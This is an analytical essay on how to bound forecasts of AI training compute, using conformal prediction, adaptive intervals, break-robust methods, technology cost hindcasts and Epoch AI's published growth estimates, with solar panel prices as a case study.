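The same calculation applies to the claim that no training run will pass 4×10^30 FLOP before mid-2030. If compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, it reaches 1.6×10^30 FLOP by then, which is 0.94 below the limit in natural logs. Dividing by 15, the value of τ(τ+1)/2 for five years, gives a breakdown value of 0.063. The claim fails if the log growth rate rises by more than 0.063 every year. A rise of 0.063 a year would take growth from 5x now to 6.8x in the fifth year.

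By contrast, the claim that some run will reach 2×10^29 FLOP by mid-2030 has a breakdown value of 0.14. It would fail only if growth slowed to about 2.5x a year by the fifth year. This second claim can therefore withstand a steady change in the growth rate about twice as large as the first can.

Neither number is a probability, so a forecaster still has to judge whether changes of that size are likely. The log rate for AI chip sales fell by 0.88 from 2023 to 2024, six times the second breakdown value. If the log rate for training compute fell by 0.88 next year and stayed at the lower level, the largest run in mid-2030 would use only about 2×10^28 FLOP.

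These breakdown values also assume that the current rate is known. If the true rate is 6x, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the first claim's breakdown value drops to about 0.002, and the claim fails under almost any acceleration.

### Bounds from past forecast errors

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into an interval. The forecaster makes predictions for n past cases that were not used to fit the model, and sorts the errors by size. For 90% coverage, they take the error whose rank is 0.9 × (n+1), rounded up, and extend the interval that far on either side of the new forecast. If the past and future errors are exchangeable, the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is and whatever the distribution of the errors. A forecaster who wants only an upper bound can rank the errors by how far the outcome exceeded the forecast.

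This guarantee requires more data than AI trends usually provide. With nine past errors, a 90% interval extends as far as the largest error. With eight, the interval is infinite because the rule uses the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. A 95% interval needs 19 errors, the same number as for a ceiling based on the highest past rate, because both methods are based on ranks.

Five-year forecasts are harder still. Suppose a forecaster has a dozen yearly points and needs at least three to fit a trend. They can make test forecasts from years 3 to 7 and score them in years 8 to 12, which gives five errors. With five errors, a finite interval can guarantee at most 5/6 coverage, or 83%. Even that figure is too high, because the test periods overlap. All five include growth in year 8, so an unusual year 8 would distort every error.

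Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage the method can lose when the data aren't exchangeable. They give each past case i a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, so that recent cases can count for more. Let dᵢ measure how much the distribution of the whole series would change if case i and the new case swapped places, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. The loss of coverage is then at most

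Σaᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σaᵢ)

If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and so is the loss. Otherwise, a forecaster can reduce the loss by giving low weights to the cases that differ most from the new one. The formula holds however the data change. But nobody can observe the dᵢ for a future case, so anyone who relies on the result is assuming that the weighted sum is small.

If the distribution drifts by at most ε at each step, and the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.99, the value used in the simulations, even a drift of 0.001 per step could reduce coverage by up to 20 percentage points. If the distribution last changed abruptly k steps ago, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this bound takes about 300 steps to fall to 5 percentage points.

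Lower values of ρ discount old data faster, but they also reduce the total weight of the data. A 90% interval is finite only if the weights add up to at least 9. At ρ = 0.95, twelve errors have a total weight of 8.7, so the interval is infinite. At ρ = 0.9, the interval is always infinite because the total stays below 9 however long the record is.

The method works well on long series. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations with two abrupt changes, and ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered the true value 83.5% of the time. Weighting the errors raised this to 88.4%. Also weighting recent data in the fitted model raised it to 90.6% and made the intervals about 30% narrower than the ordinary ones. On 3,444 observations of Australian electricity transfers, using both kinds of weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.3%.

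All of these gains come from giving less weight to data from before a change that had already happened. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions when the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the record. AI forecasters face this problem when a structural break occurs after the forecast date.

### Intervals that adjust after each miss

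Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up on guaranteeing each interval and aimed at the long-run average instead. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 10%, and α(t) the miss rate that the forecaster uses to set the interval at time t. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it:

α(t+1) = α(t) + s × (α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't, and s is a step size. With a 10% target and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

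Over T forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + s) / (T × s)

where α(1) is the starting rate. This holds for any data whatsoever, including data with drift and breaks. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, fitting each forecast to the previous 1,250 trading days. It kept coverage near 90% throughout, while fixed intervals failed badly for some stocks, among them the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

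For a dozen forecasts with the same settings, however, the formula allows a difference of up to 15 (1,500 percentage points), so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 percentage points takes about 3,600 forecasts.

A larger step size tightens the guarantee without making the forecasts more useful. With s = 0.5, the formula limits the miss rate over twelve forecasts to about 33%. But a single miss would then push α(t) from 0.1 to −0.35, and because the method gives an infinite interval whenever α(t) is negative, the next seven intervals would all be infinite. They could not miss, which would bring the average miss rate back down, but they would provide no information about compute.

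Long-run average coverage is a poor guide to the reliability of any single forecast. A forecaster who gave infinite intervals nine times out of ten, and intervals that could not contain the outcome the tenth time, would have exactly 90% coverage. Five-year forecasts also take five years to check, so by the time the first miss was known, the forecaster would have issued several more forecasts with the same flaw.

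Later versions adapt faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method uses past errors but keeps the update rule, so the same long-run guarantee holds. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds on coverage over shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. Both versions still need a stream of outcomes to learn from.

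### Forecasting after a break

Methods for series with breaks are meant to estimate the current growth rate quickly. They improve forecasts after a break has happened but do not protect against the next one.

The simplest decision is how many past years to average. Suppose the log rate changed by Δ two years ago, and yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging only the two years since the change gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.25/2 = 0.125. Averaging eight years cuts the variance to 0.031, but six of those years reflect the old rate, which adds a bias of 0.75Δ. The eight-year average is more accurate only if Δ is below about 0.41.

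The best choice is often in between. For a break of 0.4, averaging three years, including one from before the break, gives a smaller expected squared error than either. The econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that including some data from before a break can improve a forecast. After a break as large as the one in AI chip sales, though, including even one earlier year increases the expected squared error.

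For a one-sided bound, the direction of the bias matters as well as its size. After a slowdown, including data from older years makes the estimated growth rate too high, so a cautious forecaster might use a long window for an upper bound and a short one for a lower bound.

Intercept correction, which David Hendry and his co-authors have long studied, adds a model's latest error to its future forecasts. If compute is now twice as high as a fitted trend line predicted, the forecaster doubles all later forecasts. This removes the error caused by a lasting shift in the level, but if the latest value was high only by chance, the correction carries that error forward. With a known trend line and independent noise, the correction doubles the variance of the forecast error when there was no shift, and it lowers the mean squared error only when the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the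 noise.

Intercept correction doesn't help when the growth rate has changed, because the corrected forecast still rises at the old slope. A more drastic method replaces the average growth rate with the latest year's. It adapts to a new rate within a year, but it treats all of that year's noise as part of the trend. With noise of 0.5, a five-year forecast would typically be off by 2.5 log units, a factor of 12, from this source alone. A forecast based on an eight-year average would typically be off by a factor of 2.4 if the rate had been constant. Using the latest year alone is better only if the rate changed by more than about 0.53 just before that year.

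### Models with a moving slope

State-space models choose between these extremes automatically. They treat the true growth rate as a hidden quantity that moves from year to year, with each year's observed growth as a noisy measurement of it. The drifting-rate model is one example. After each year, the forecaster updates the estimated rate:

new estimate = old estimate + G × (observed growth − old estimate)

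The gain G lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the drift is relative to the noise. In the invented example, the drift is 0.2 and the noise is 0.5, so G settles at about 0.33. The latest year then gets about 33% of the weight, the year before 22%, the year before that 15%, and so on.

This weighting reduces the error from an out-of-date average. In the invented example, it lowers the 95% upper bound five years ahead from about 120 times the median forecast to about 85 times. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from future drift and noise, which no estimate of the current rate can remove. Even if today's underlying rate were known exactly, the bound would be about 34 times the median with the same t multiplier. A damped version, in which growth fades over the forecast period, lowers the forecast but adds an assumption about how fast growth fades.

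The guarantee also depends on the assumed size and shape of the drift. A normal distribution makes large breaks nearly impossible. With a drift of 0.2, a lasting one-year change as large as the 0.88 fall in chip sales would be more than four standard deviations from zero and should occur less than once in 50,000 years. Epoch AI's chip figures include such a change within about three years. A distribution with heavier tails would allow such breaks, but the forecaster would have to choose how heavy to make the tails with almost no data to guide the choice.

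## Forecasts of other technologies tested against their history

The record of AI compute is too short to show whether its growth rate drifts. Other technologies have longer records, so forecasters can test the formulas on those. They forecast from only the data up to some past date, then score the forecast against what followed, which is called a hindcast.

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of unit cost, the cost of one unit of output, such as a watt of solar panel capacity. They began with 66 technologies, from industrial chemicals and beer to transistors, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in log cost, projected the cost forward at that average rate and compared the projection with the actual cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. AI data series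 are often not much longer than this short five-change window.

The forecasts provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they overlap and a large share come from the longest records. Judging by the record lengths, American milk accounts for 1,270 of them. Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, the only technologies that improved at a log rate above 0.3 a year, account for about 1,040 in total, or 16%. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. To allow for the overlap, they simulated many artificial datasets of the same shape and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

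### How fast the errors grew

Each error was divided by the yearly noise K, estimated from the same five changes, so that technologies with very different volatility could be pooled. With a five-change window, the random-walk formula predicts that the squared error at 20 years should be 83 times the squared error at one year.

The actual errors grew at roughly the predicted pace. But the formula that assumes independent shocks understated the squared errors by about a factor of two, because shocks tended to carry over into the next year. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year's growth. At most horizons, this assumption widens a bound by about 40% in log terms.

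The evidence for some carry-over is stronger than the evidence for the 63% figure. Estimates from the individual records averaged only about 25%. Farmer and Lafond chose 63% because it reproduced the forecast errors, so a good match at that value isn't an independent test of coverage. The model also leaves out structural breaks that are present in the data, and the 63% may partly reflect their effect. Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

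Still, the results are evidence against strong drift in these technologies. If drift had been as strong relative to the noise as in the invented example, it would have multiplied the squared errors by about 1.3 at one year and by more than six at 20 years. The hindcasts show no such divergence.

The length of the window gives a second check on how much rates drift. If they drifted as strongly as in the invented example, forecasts would be most accurate with a window of about four changes. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, roughly as expected if rates were stable. Under the formulas for a drifting rate with independent shocks, a best window of 16 or more implies yearly drift of at most about 11% of the noise. With that much drift, the five-year upper bound in the invented example would be about 18 times the median instead of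 120 times.

This result describes the average technology and doesn't rule out a large break in any one of them. It also comes from fewer technologies as the window grows, because fewer than a third of the records are long enough for windows beyond 16.

At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. This evidence is limited, because only 20 of the 53 records are long enough for a 12-year forecast and only nine for a 20-year one.

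### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they dropped 13 that failed a significance test, including crude oil, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear power, whose costs rose at a log rate of 0.13 a year. But the test used each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster in the middle of the record could not have seen. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled could fail the test and be left out of the sample.

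Leaving out the other 13 technologies makes a minimum bound on progress look safer than it is. If, for illustration, such a bound failed 5% of the time for the 53 included technologies and half the time for the 13 missing ones, it would fail about 14% of the time overall. A maximum bound doesn't have this problem, because the missing technologies are the slow ones.

AI compute and algorithms have improved quickly so far, but so had some technologies that later stalled, and forecasters can't tell whether AI will stall too. An estimate of the latest date by which AI will reach a given level therefore needs a wider margin than the record of the 53 successful technologies suggests.

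### Faster technologies are more volatile

Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improves, the less steadily it does so. A straight line fits the relationship closely, with an R² of 0.87:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

They knew of no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

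A curve in which K rises with the 0.72 power of the improvement rate fits somewhat less well, with an R² of 0.73 measured on its own logarithmic scale. The two fits give similar values of K for slowly improving technologies but diverge as the improvement rate increases.

| Technology | Improvement rate (log, per year) | Actual K | K from the line | K from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
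| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Forty-eight of the 53 technologies improved at a log rate of about 0.12 or less, so the fit at higher rates depends on the other five. DNA sequencing strongly influences the slope.

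Suppose something improves 3x a year, a log rate of 1.10, and has 11 past changes on record. If the rate holds, it improves 243x in five years. The line gives a K of 0.86. With that K and the t distribution for 11 changes, the random-walk formula gives one-sided 95% bounds of about 4x and 16,000x on the five-year improvement, equivalent to average growth of 1.3x and 6.9x a year.

The bounds change a great deal with the choice of fit and with the carry-over of shocks:

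| Assumptions | Lower 95% bound | Median | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, independent shocks | 4x | 243x | 16,000x |
| Line, 63% carry-over | 1x | 243x | 56,000x |
| Curve, independent shocks | 17x | 243x | 3,400x |
| Curve, 63% carry-over | 8x | 243x | 7,700x |

With the line and the carry-over, the lower bound allows almost no progress in five years. None of these figures is a forecast for AI. Growth of 3x a year is faster than anything in the data, where the fastest trend is DNA sequencing at 2.3x. The data are also unit costs, which may behave differently from a quantity such as training compute. A forecaster with a usable record should estimate K from that record. The relationship is more useful as a warning that a fast trend may look smooth because its record is short.

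### Adding production to the forecast

A forecaster might try to narrow the bounds by predicting progress from one of its causes instead of from time alone. For unit costs, the usual choice is experience, measured by cumulative production. On an experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, the fall has been about 23%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well six formulas forecast progress in 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. The experience curve forecast best, but a simple time trend was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between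 the remaining formulas.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the test on 51 technologies using random-walk models. Even when future production was treated as known, the experience-curve forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the time-trend forecasts. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one.

The two methods make nearly the same forecast because production had grown roughly exponentially in most of these industries. Cumulative production smooths out the fluctuations in annual production, so it grows at a nearly steady rate. The forecasts would differ if production stalled or surged, but the sample provides little evidence about such cases because it includes only technologies whose production grew. The result does not show that causes are unimportant, because a cause that has always grown steadily is hard to distinguish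 from time. Forecasters may learn how much it mattered only when its growth changes.

The 2017 study also gives a reason to be less confident that growth rates are stable. The amount of carry-over that best fitted the errors changed with the window length and the maximum horizon, which the study takes as a sign of non-stationarity or a wrong model. It also warns of a strong sample bias, since most of the data came from published experience curves, and researchers may be more likely to publish a curve when costs have fallen.

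### Trends that fade

Forecasters in business and economics often assume that growth will slow. The damped-trend method, which Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced in 1985, multiplies the growth rate by a factor below 1 each year. It did well in the M competitions and became a standard benchmark in them. Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have used these competitions since 1982 to compare forecasting methods on large collections of time series.

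With a damping factor of 0.9, a trend of 3x a year gives a gain of 57x after five years instead of 243x. After ten years it gives about 630x instead of 59,000x. The total gain cannot exceed 3^9, or about 20,000x, because the yearly log rates never add up to more than nine times the initial rate.

The ceiling in a damped-trend forecast comes from the damping factor and doesn't limit what can happen. The M competitions showed that damping often improves the central forecast, but yearly forecasts in the third competition, held in 2000, extended only six years ahead, and most series came from business, economics and demography. Damping can justify a lower central estimate or a more cautious lower bound. An upper bound still has to allow for the growth rate holding steady or rising, since AI trends have sometimes accelerated.

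The technology hindcasts support at most light damping. If cost improvement had usually slowed by 10% a year, undamped forecasts would have been clearly too optimistic well before the eleventh year.

### The 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar panels, starting from $0.82 a watt in 2013. They assumed an average fall of about 10% a year, noise of 0.15 and 63% carry-over, and fitted the trend to 33 past changes. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

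Farmer and Lafond's formula puts the median solar panel price for 2025 at $0.25 a watt, with a 95% range of $0.05 to $1.23, all in 2013 dollars. The benchmark export price for Chinese panels was $0.088 a watt in November 2025, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025). American prices have risen by roughly a third since 2013, so the export price was about $0.065 in 2013 dollars. This was inside the 95% range but right at the one-sided 95% lower bound of $0.064. If Farmer and Lafond had assumed independent shocks, the lower bound would have been $0.091, and the actual price would have been below it even before adjusting for inflation.

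pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reports that the benchmark then rose more than 30% in about five weeks, to $0.115 in January 2026. By November 2026, export prices were falling slightly again. The January price is about half the forecast's 2026 median of $0.22, and even lower after adjusting for inflation, but it is well within the forecast range. The comparison is imperfect because the original forecast used average selling prices, which may be higher than Chinese export prices.

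The forecast held, but the price followed a path that was very unlikely under the model. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024. A halving is a log change of −0.69, about four standard deviations below the expected −0.10. If the noise is normally distributed, a fall that large should occur less than once in 20,000 years.

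CSIS traces much of the fall to China's 2020 climate pledge, after which local governments offered solar manufacturers land, tax breaks and finance. By 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as customers installed. IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar programme, describes the resulting prices as unsustainably low for manufacturers. Some of the fall therefore came from lower manufacturer profits and may not last. Price data alone can't show how much came from lower profits and how much from lasting cuts in production costs, and a forecast based on data up to 2013 could not have anticipated a policy adopted in 2020.

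Panel prices fell further than forecast, but the cost of solar electricity fell less than forecast because it also includes land, installation and finance. Nagy and colleagues had forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They put the cost for larger plants at two-thirds of that, or about 2.3 cents. The actual figure for large plants was 4.4 cents, according to International Renewable Energy Agency data reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Inflation explains part of the gap, and the result is within their expected error.

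The forecast of quantity was less accurate. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown 42.5% a year for three decades and calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that continued. On that trend, its share would have been about 11% in 2025. IEA PVPS estimates that solar could supply at least 10% of the world's electricity that year. That is around 4% of energy, using Farmer and Lafond's figure that electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use, so the trend was too high by a factor of nearly three. They gave no error bars for the calculation and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

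Extending solar's old growth rate overestimated its share of electricity, so the extrapolation worked as an upper bound on that share but not as a latest date for reaching 20%. Expert forecasts were too low. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar supplying 16% of electricity in 2050, a level it now looks likely to reach much sooner.

### From unit costs to AI compute

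Training compute is a quantity, like solar output, and depends on both the price of computation and how much developers spend. The cost hindcasts test only forecasts of price. If the price of computation fell as fast as transistor costs did in Farmer and Lafond's data, it would contribute a log rate of 0.50 a year to the growth of training compute. Growth of 5x a year is a log rate of 1.61, so the remaining 1.11, equivalent to 3x a year and more than two-thirds of the total, would have to come from larger budgets and longer training runs.

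Spending can change faster than production costs, because a few companies can raise or cut their budgets within a year. Errors in forecasting the two may partly offset each other. If demand for AI chips fell short of supply, as it did for solar panels, chip prices would probably fall and each dollar would buy more compute. A boom could cause shortages that raise prices. But the cost hindcasts do not measure the size of this offset, so they can't justify a narrower bound on compute.

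The hindcasts are more relevant to the price of computation and perhaps to algorithmic progress, which resembles a unit cost because it measures the compute needed for a given performance. A random walk with carry-over is a reasonable starting point for both, with a wider range on the slow side because some technologies stall. The growth of solar energy is the closer precedent for training compute, and it fell well behind its trend even while panels became cheaper than forecast.

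## Measured growth in training compute

Researchers have published growth rates for training compute since 2018, so readers can now check whether each estimate fell within the range of the previous one.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first measurement in *AI and Compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. In 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* used a broader sample and found much slower growth. Compute doubled about every 20 months in the long early era, then every six months in the deep-learning era that began in 2010. The third era was a series of unusually large models from about 2016, whose compute grew more slowly than in the deep-learning era. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with more than three times as many models,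 and it now publishes a running estimate for language models.

| Published | Sample | Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Largest runs | from 2012 | 11.5x | – |
| 2022 | Notable models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 3.8–5.3x (95%) |
| 2022 | Large-scale models | 2016–2022 | 2.3x | 1.6–3.0x (95%) |
| 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x (90%) |
| 2024 | Ten largest models | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x (90%) |
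| 2024 | Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x (90%) |
| 2026 | Largest language models | from 2020 | 5x | 4–6x (90%) |

Notable models are those that were highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used. The "ten largest" rows include every model that was among the ten largest when it came out.

OpenAI's 2018 growth rate of 11.5x a year is far above all later rates, so it has held as an upper bound but would have failed badly as a lower bound. GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model, used about 3×10^23 FLOP. If training compute had grown 11.5x a year from there, it would have reached about 8×10^28 FLOP by mid-2025, more than 150 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

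The 2022 estimate for notable models did better, since the 2024 figure fell inside its interval. But the two estimates share twelve years of data, so they were likely to agree. When Epoch AI fitted only the models released after February 2022, it got 4.4x a year with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which includes OpenAI's rate from 2018. Two years of new data were not enough to distinguish a continued trend from a large change in either direction.

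The 2022 estimate of training compute growth for large-scale models was too low. Its interval ended at 3.0x per year, while the 2024 interval for the ten largest models started at 3.6x. Part of the gap comes from a change in how the frontier was defined.

### Intervals tested on later models

Epoch AI also estimated the growth in training compute that a forecaster would have measured just before GPT-3. It was 3.2x a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for the ten largest (5.9x to 8.0x). From GPT-3 to Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023 and used an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.3x a year. That rate is above the first interval and below the second.

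The errors in predicted compute were moderate. A ceiling of 3.8x a year would have put the largest run of December 2023 at 3.3×10^25 FLOP at most, and a floor of 5.9x would have put it at 1.6×10^26 FLOP at least. Epoch AI considers the exercise reasonably successful because the two samples together suggested growth of 3x to 7x a year, and the outcome fell within that range. But after only three and a half years, that range spans 1.4×10^25 to 2.9×10^26 FLOP, a factor of 20. The disagreement between the samples was a better guide to the uncertainty than either statistical interval.

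A separate projection from 2022 was too low. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8×10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2×10^25 to 1.4×10^26. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, more than three times the top of the range. Grok 4 then roughly matched the bottom of the projected range for 2030, five years early.

Epoch AI had called these figures projections of past trends, not predictions. Its simulations varied the growth rate and the date when growth would slow, but did not account for the chance that a single training run would use far more compute than the trend implied. The largest run of a year is the most likely to do this, so a range for the trend is too narrow to use as a range for the largest run.

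### Tests for a structural break

To look for a break in the trend, Epoch AI fits four curves to the logarithm of training compute: a straight line, a line with a kink where the slope changes, a line with both a kink and a jump, and a curve that accelerates continuously. It compares them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the lower-scoring curve. For the two lines with a break, Epoch AI picks the break date that gives the lowest BIC while leaving at least ten AI models on each side. It then repeats the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

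For notable models, the straight line scored best, although the kinked line did so in 42% of resamples. The kinked line's 90% interval for recent growth ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. In some resamples, the break fell in late 2023, which left very few models to determine the slope after it.

For the ten largest models, a break won in every resample. It appears whether or not the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of 2017. Including them changes the estimated growth since the break:

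| Data | Kinked line | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3x (2.8–4.1x) | 4.4x (3.7–5.3x) |
| Without them | 4.2x (3.6–4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8–6.0x) |

A kinked line has to climb steeply to reach the AlphaGo systems and then flatten, which lowers its later slope, whereas a line with a jump can drop after 2017 and then grow faster. Epoch AI quotes 3.3x as the result with AlphaGo included, although the line with a jump scored about 6 BIC points better on the same data. Five years of growth at 4.8x a year rather than 3.3x results in about six times as much compute.

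Epoch AI prefers to exclude the two systems as atypical, because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That is sensible when estimating a typical growth rate. But they are the most relevant cases on record for an upper bound on the largest training run, because they show that a developer with an unusual project can far exceed the trend. A forecaster should therefore include them when deciding how far above the trend to set that bound.

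Epoch AI's estimate of growth in frontier training compute depends much more on how it defines the frontier than on how many models it includes. Growth since 2010 stays between 5.1x and 5.5x a year whether Epoch AI counts the five largest models or the twenty largest. Its 2022 definition, which picked models well above the average of their two-year period, gives 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x) on the 2024 data. Taking the ten largest models gives 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) for the same years and database. The two intervals do not overlap because neither includes uncertainty about the definition.

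A sample of language models can overstate sustained growth. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between mid-2017 and May 2024, but these models had started far below the largest models in other fields and were catching up. Once they caught up, growth among the ten largest language models roughly halved. Epoch AI dates the change to mid-2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

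The break around 2018 may have a similar explanation. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but if it is right, the growth rate before 2018 included a one-time gain, so that rate is a poor lower bound for later growth.

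### Chips, run length and spending

Training compute is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and run length 1.53x. On a log scale, the number of chips accounts for about two-fifths of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest.

These three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, while compute measured directly grew 4.2x a year. The two figures differ because different models are missing different data. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Gaps in the data can therefore change an estimated rate as much as a real change in the trend would.

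Chip speed is the steadiest component of growth in training compute, with an 80% interval of 1.36x to 1.48x a year. Training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. If their length had stayed constant since 2020, training compute would have grown about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. Five years of growth at the lower rate yields less than a fifth as much compute as five years at the higher rate.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5x a year, so higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute. The rest comes from cheaper computation. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, but unevenly: it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with only a year of data could have concluded either that progress had stopped or that it was twice as fast as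 the average.

Spending by the main developers has not slowed much so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. These budgets also pay for research and for serving customers, so they are weak evidence about the size of any single training run.

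The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). Chip sales have grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will fall towards 2.5x a year, which is below the interval. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

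Developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, they would be using all of it after about three years. The largest training run could still grow faster than its developer's total compute by using a larger share of it, but that share is also limited. A trend that depends on rising shares can support a forecast for two or three years, but it is a weak lower bound for ten.

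### Runs without a public estimate

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing how much compute developers used, and the leading developers have mostly stopped disclosing it. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. It rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight of the models.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores, using a relationship calibrated on models with known compute. In tests on models whose compute it knew, the inferred value was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If two models were released five years apart, an error of that size in the later one would turn true growth of 5x a year into anything from 4.3x to 5.9x, which covers almost the whole published interval. Fitting a trend to many models averages out only some of this error. Newer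 models reach a given score with less compute, so the method tends to overestimate their compute, which makes some algorithmic progress look like growth in compute. Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason.

Undisclosed runs bias the record the other way. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in late 2026, and by October no public estimate seems to have appeared for any closed frontier model released that year. If Grok 4 really were still the largest run in November 2026, the largest run would have grown only about 3.1x a year since GPT-3, a marked slowdown. But this apparent slowdown may be due entirely to secrecy.

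Data centres provide a partial check on the trend in training compute because they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. If training runs also kept getting 1.4x longer each year, compute per run could grow 4.6x a year, which is close to that trend.

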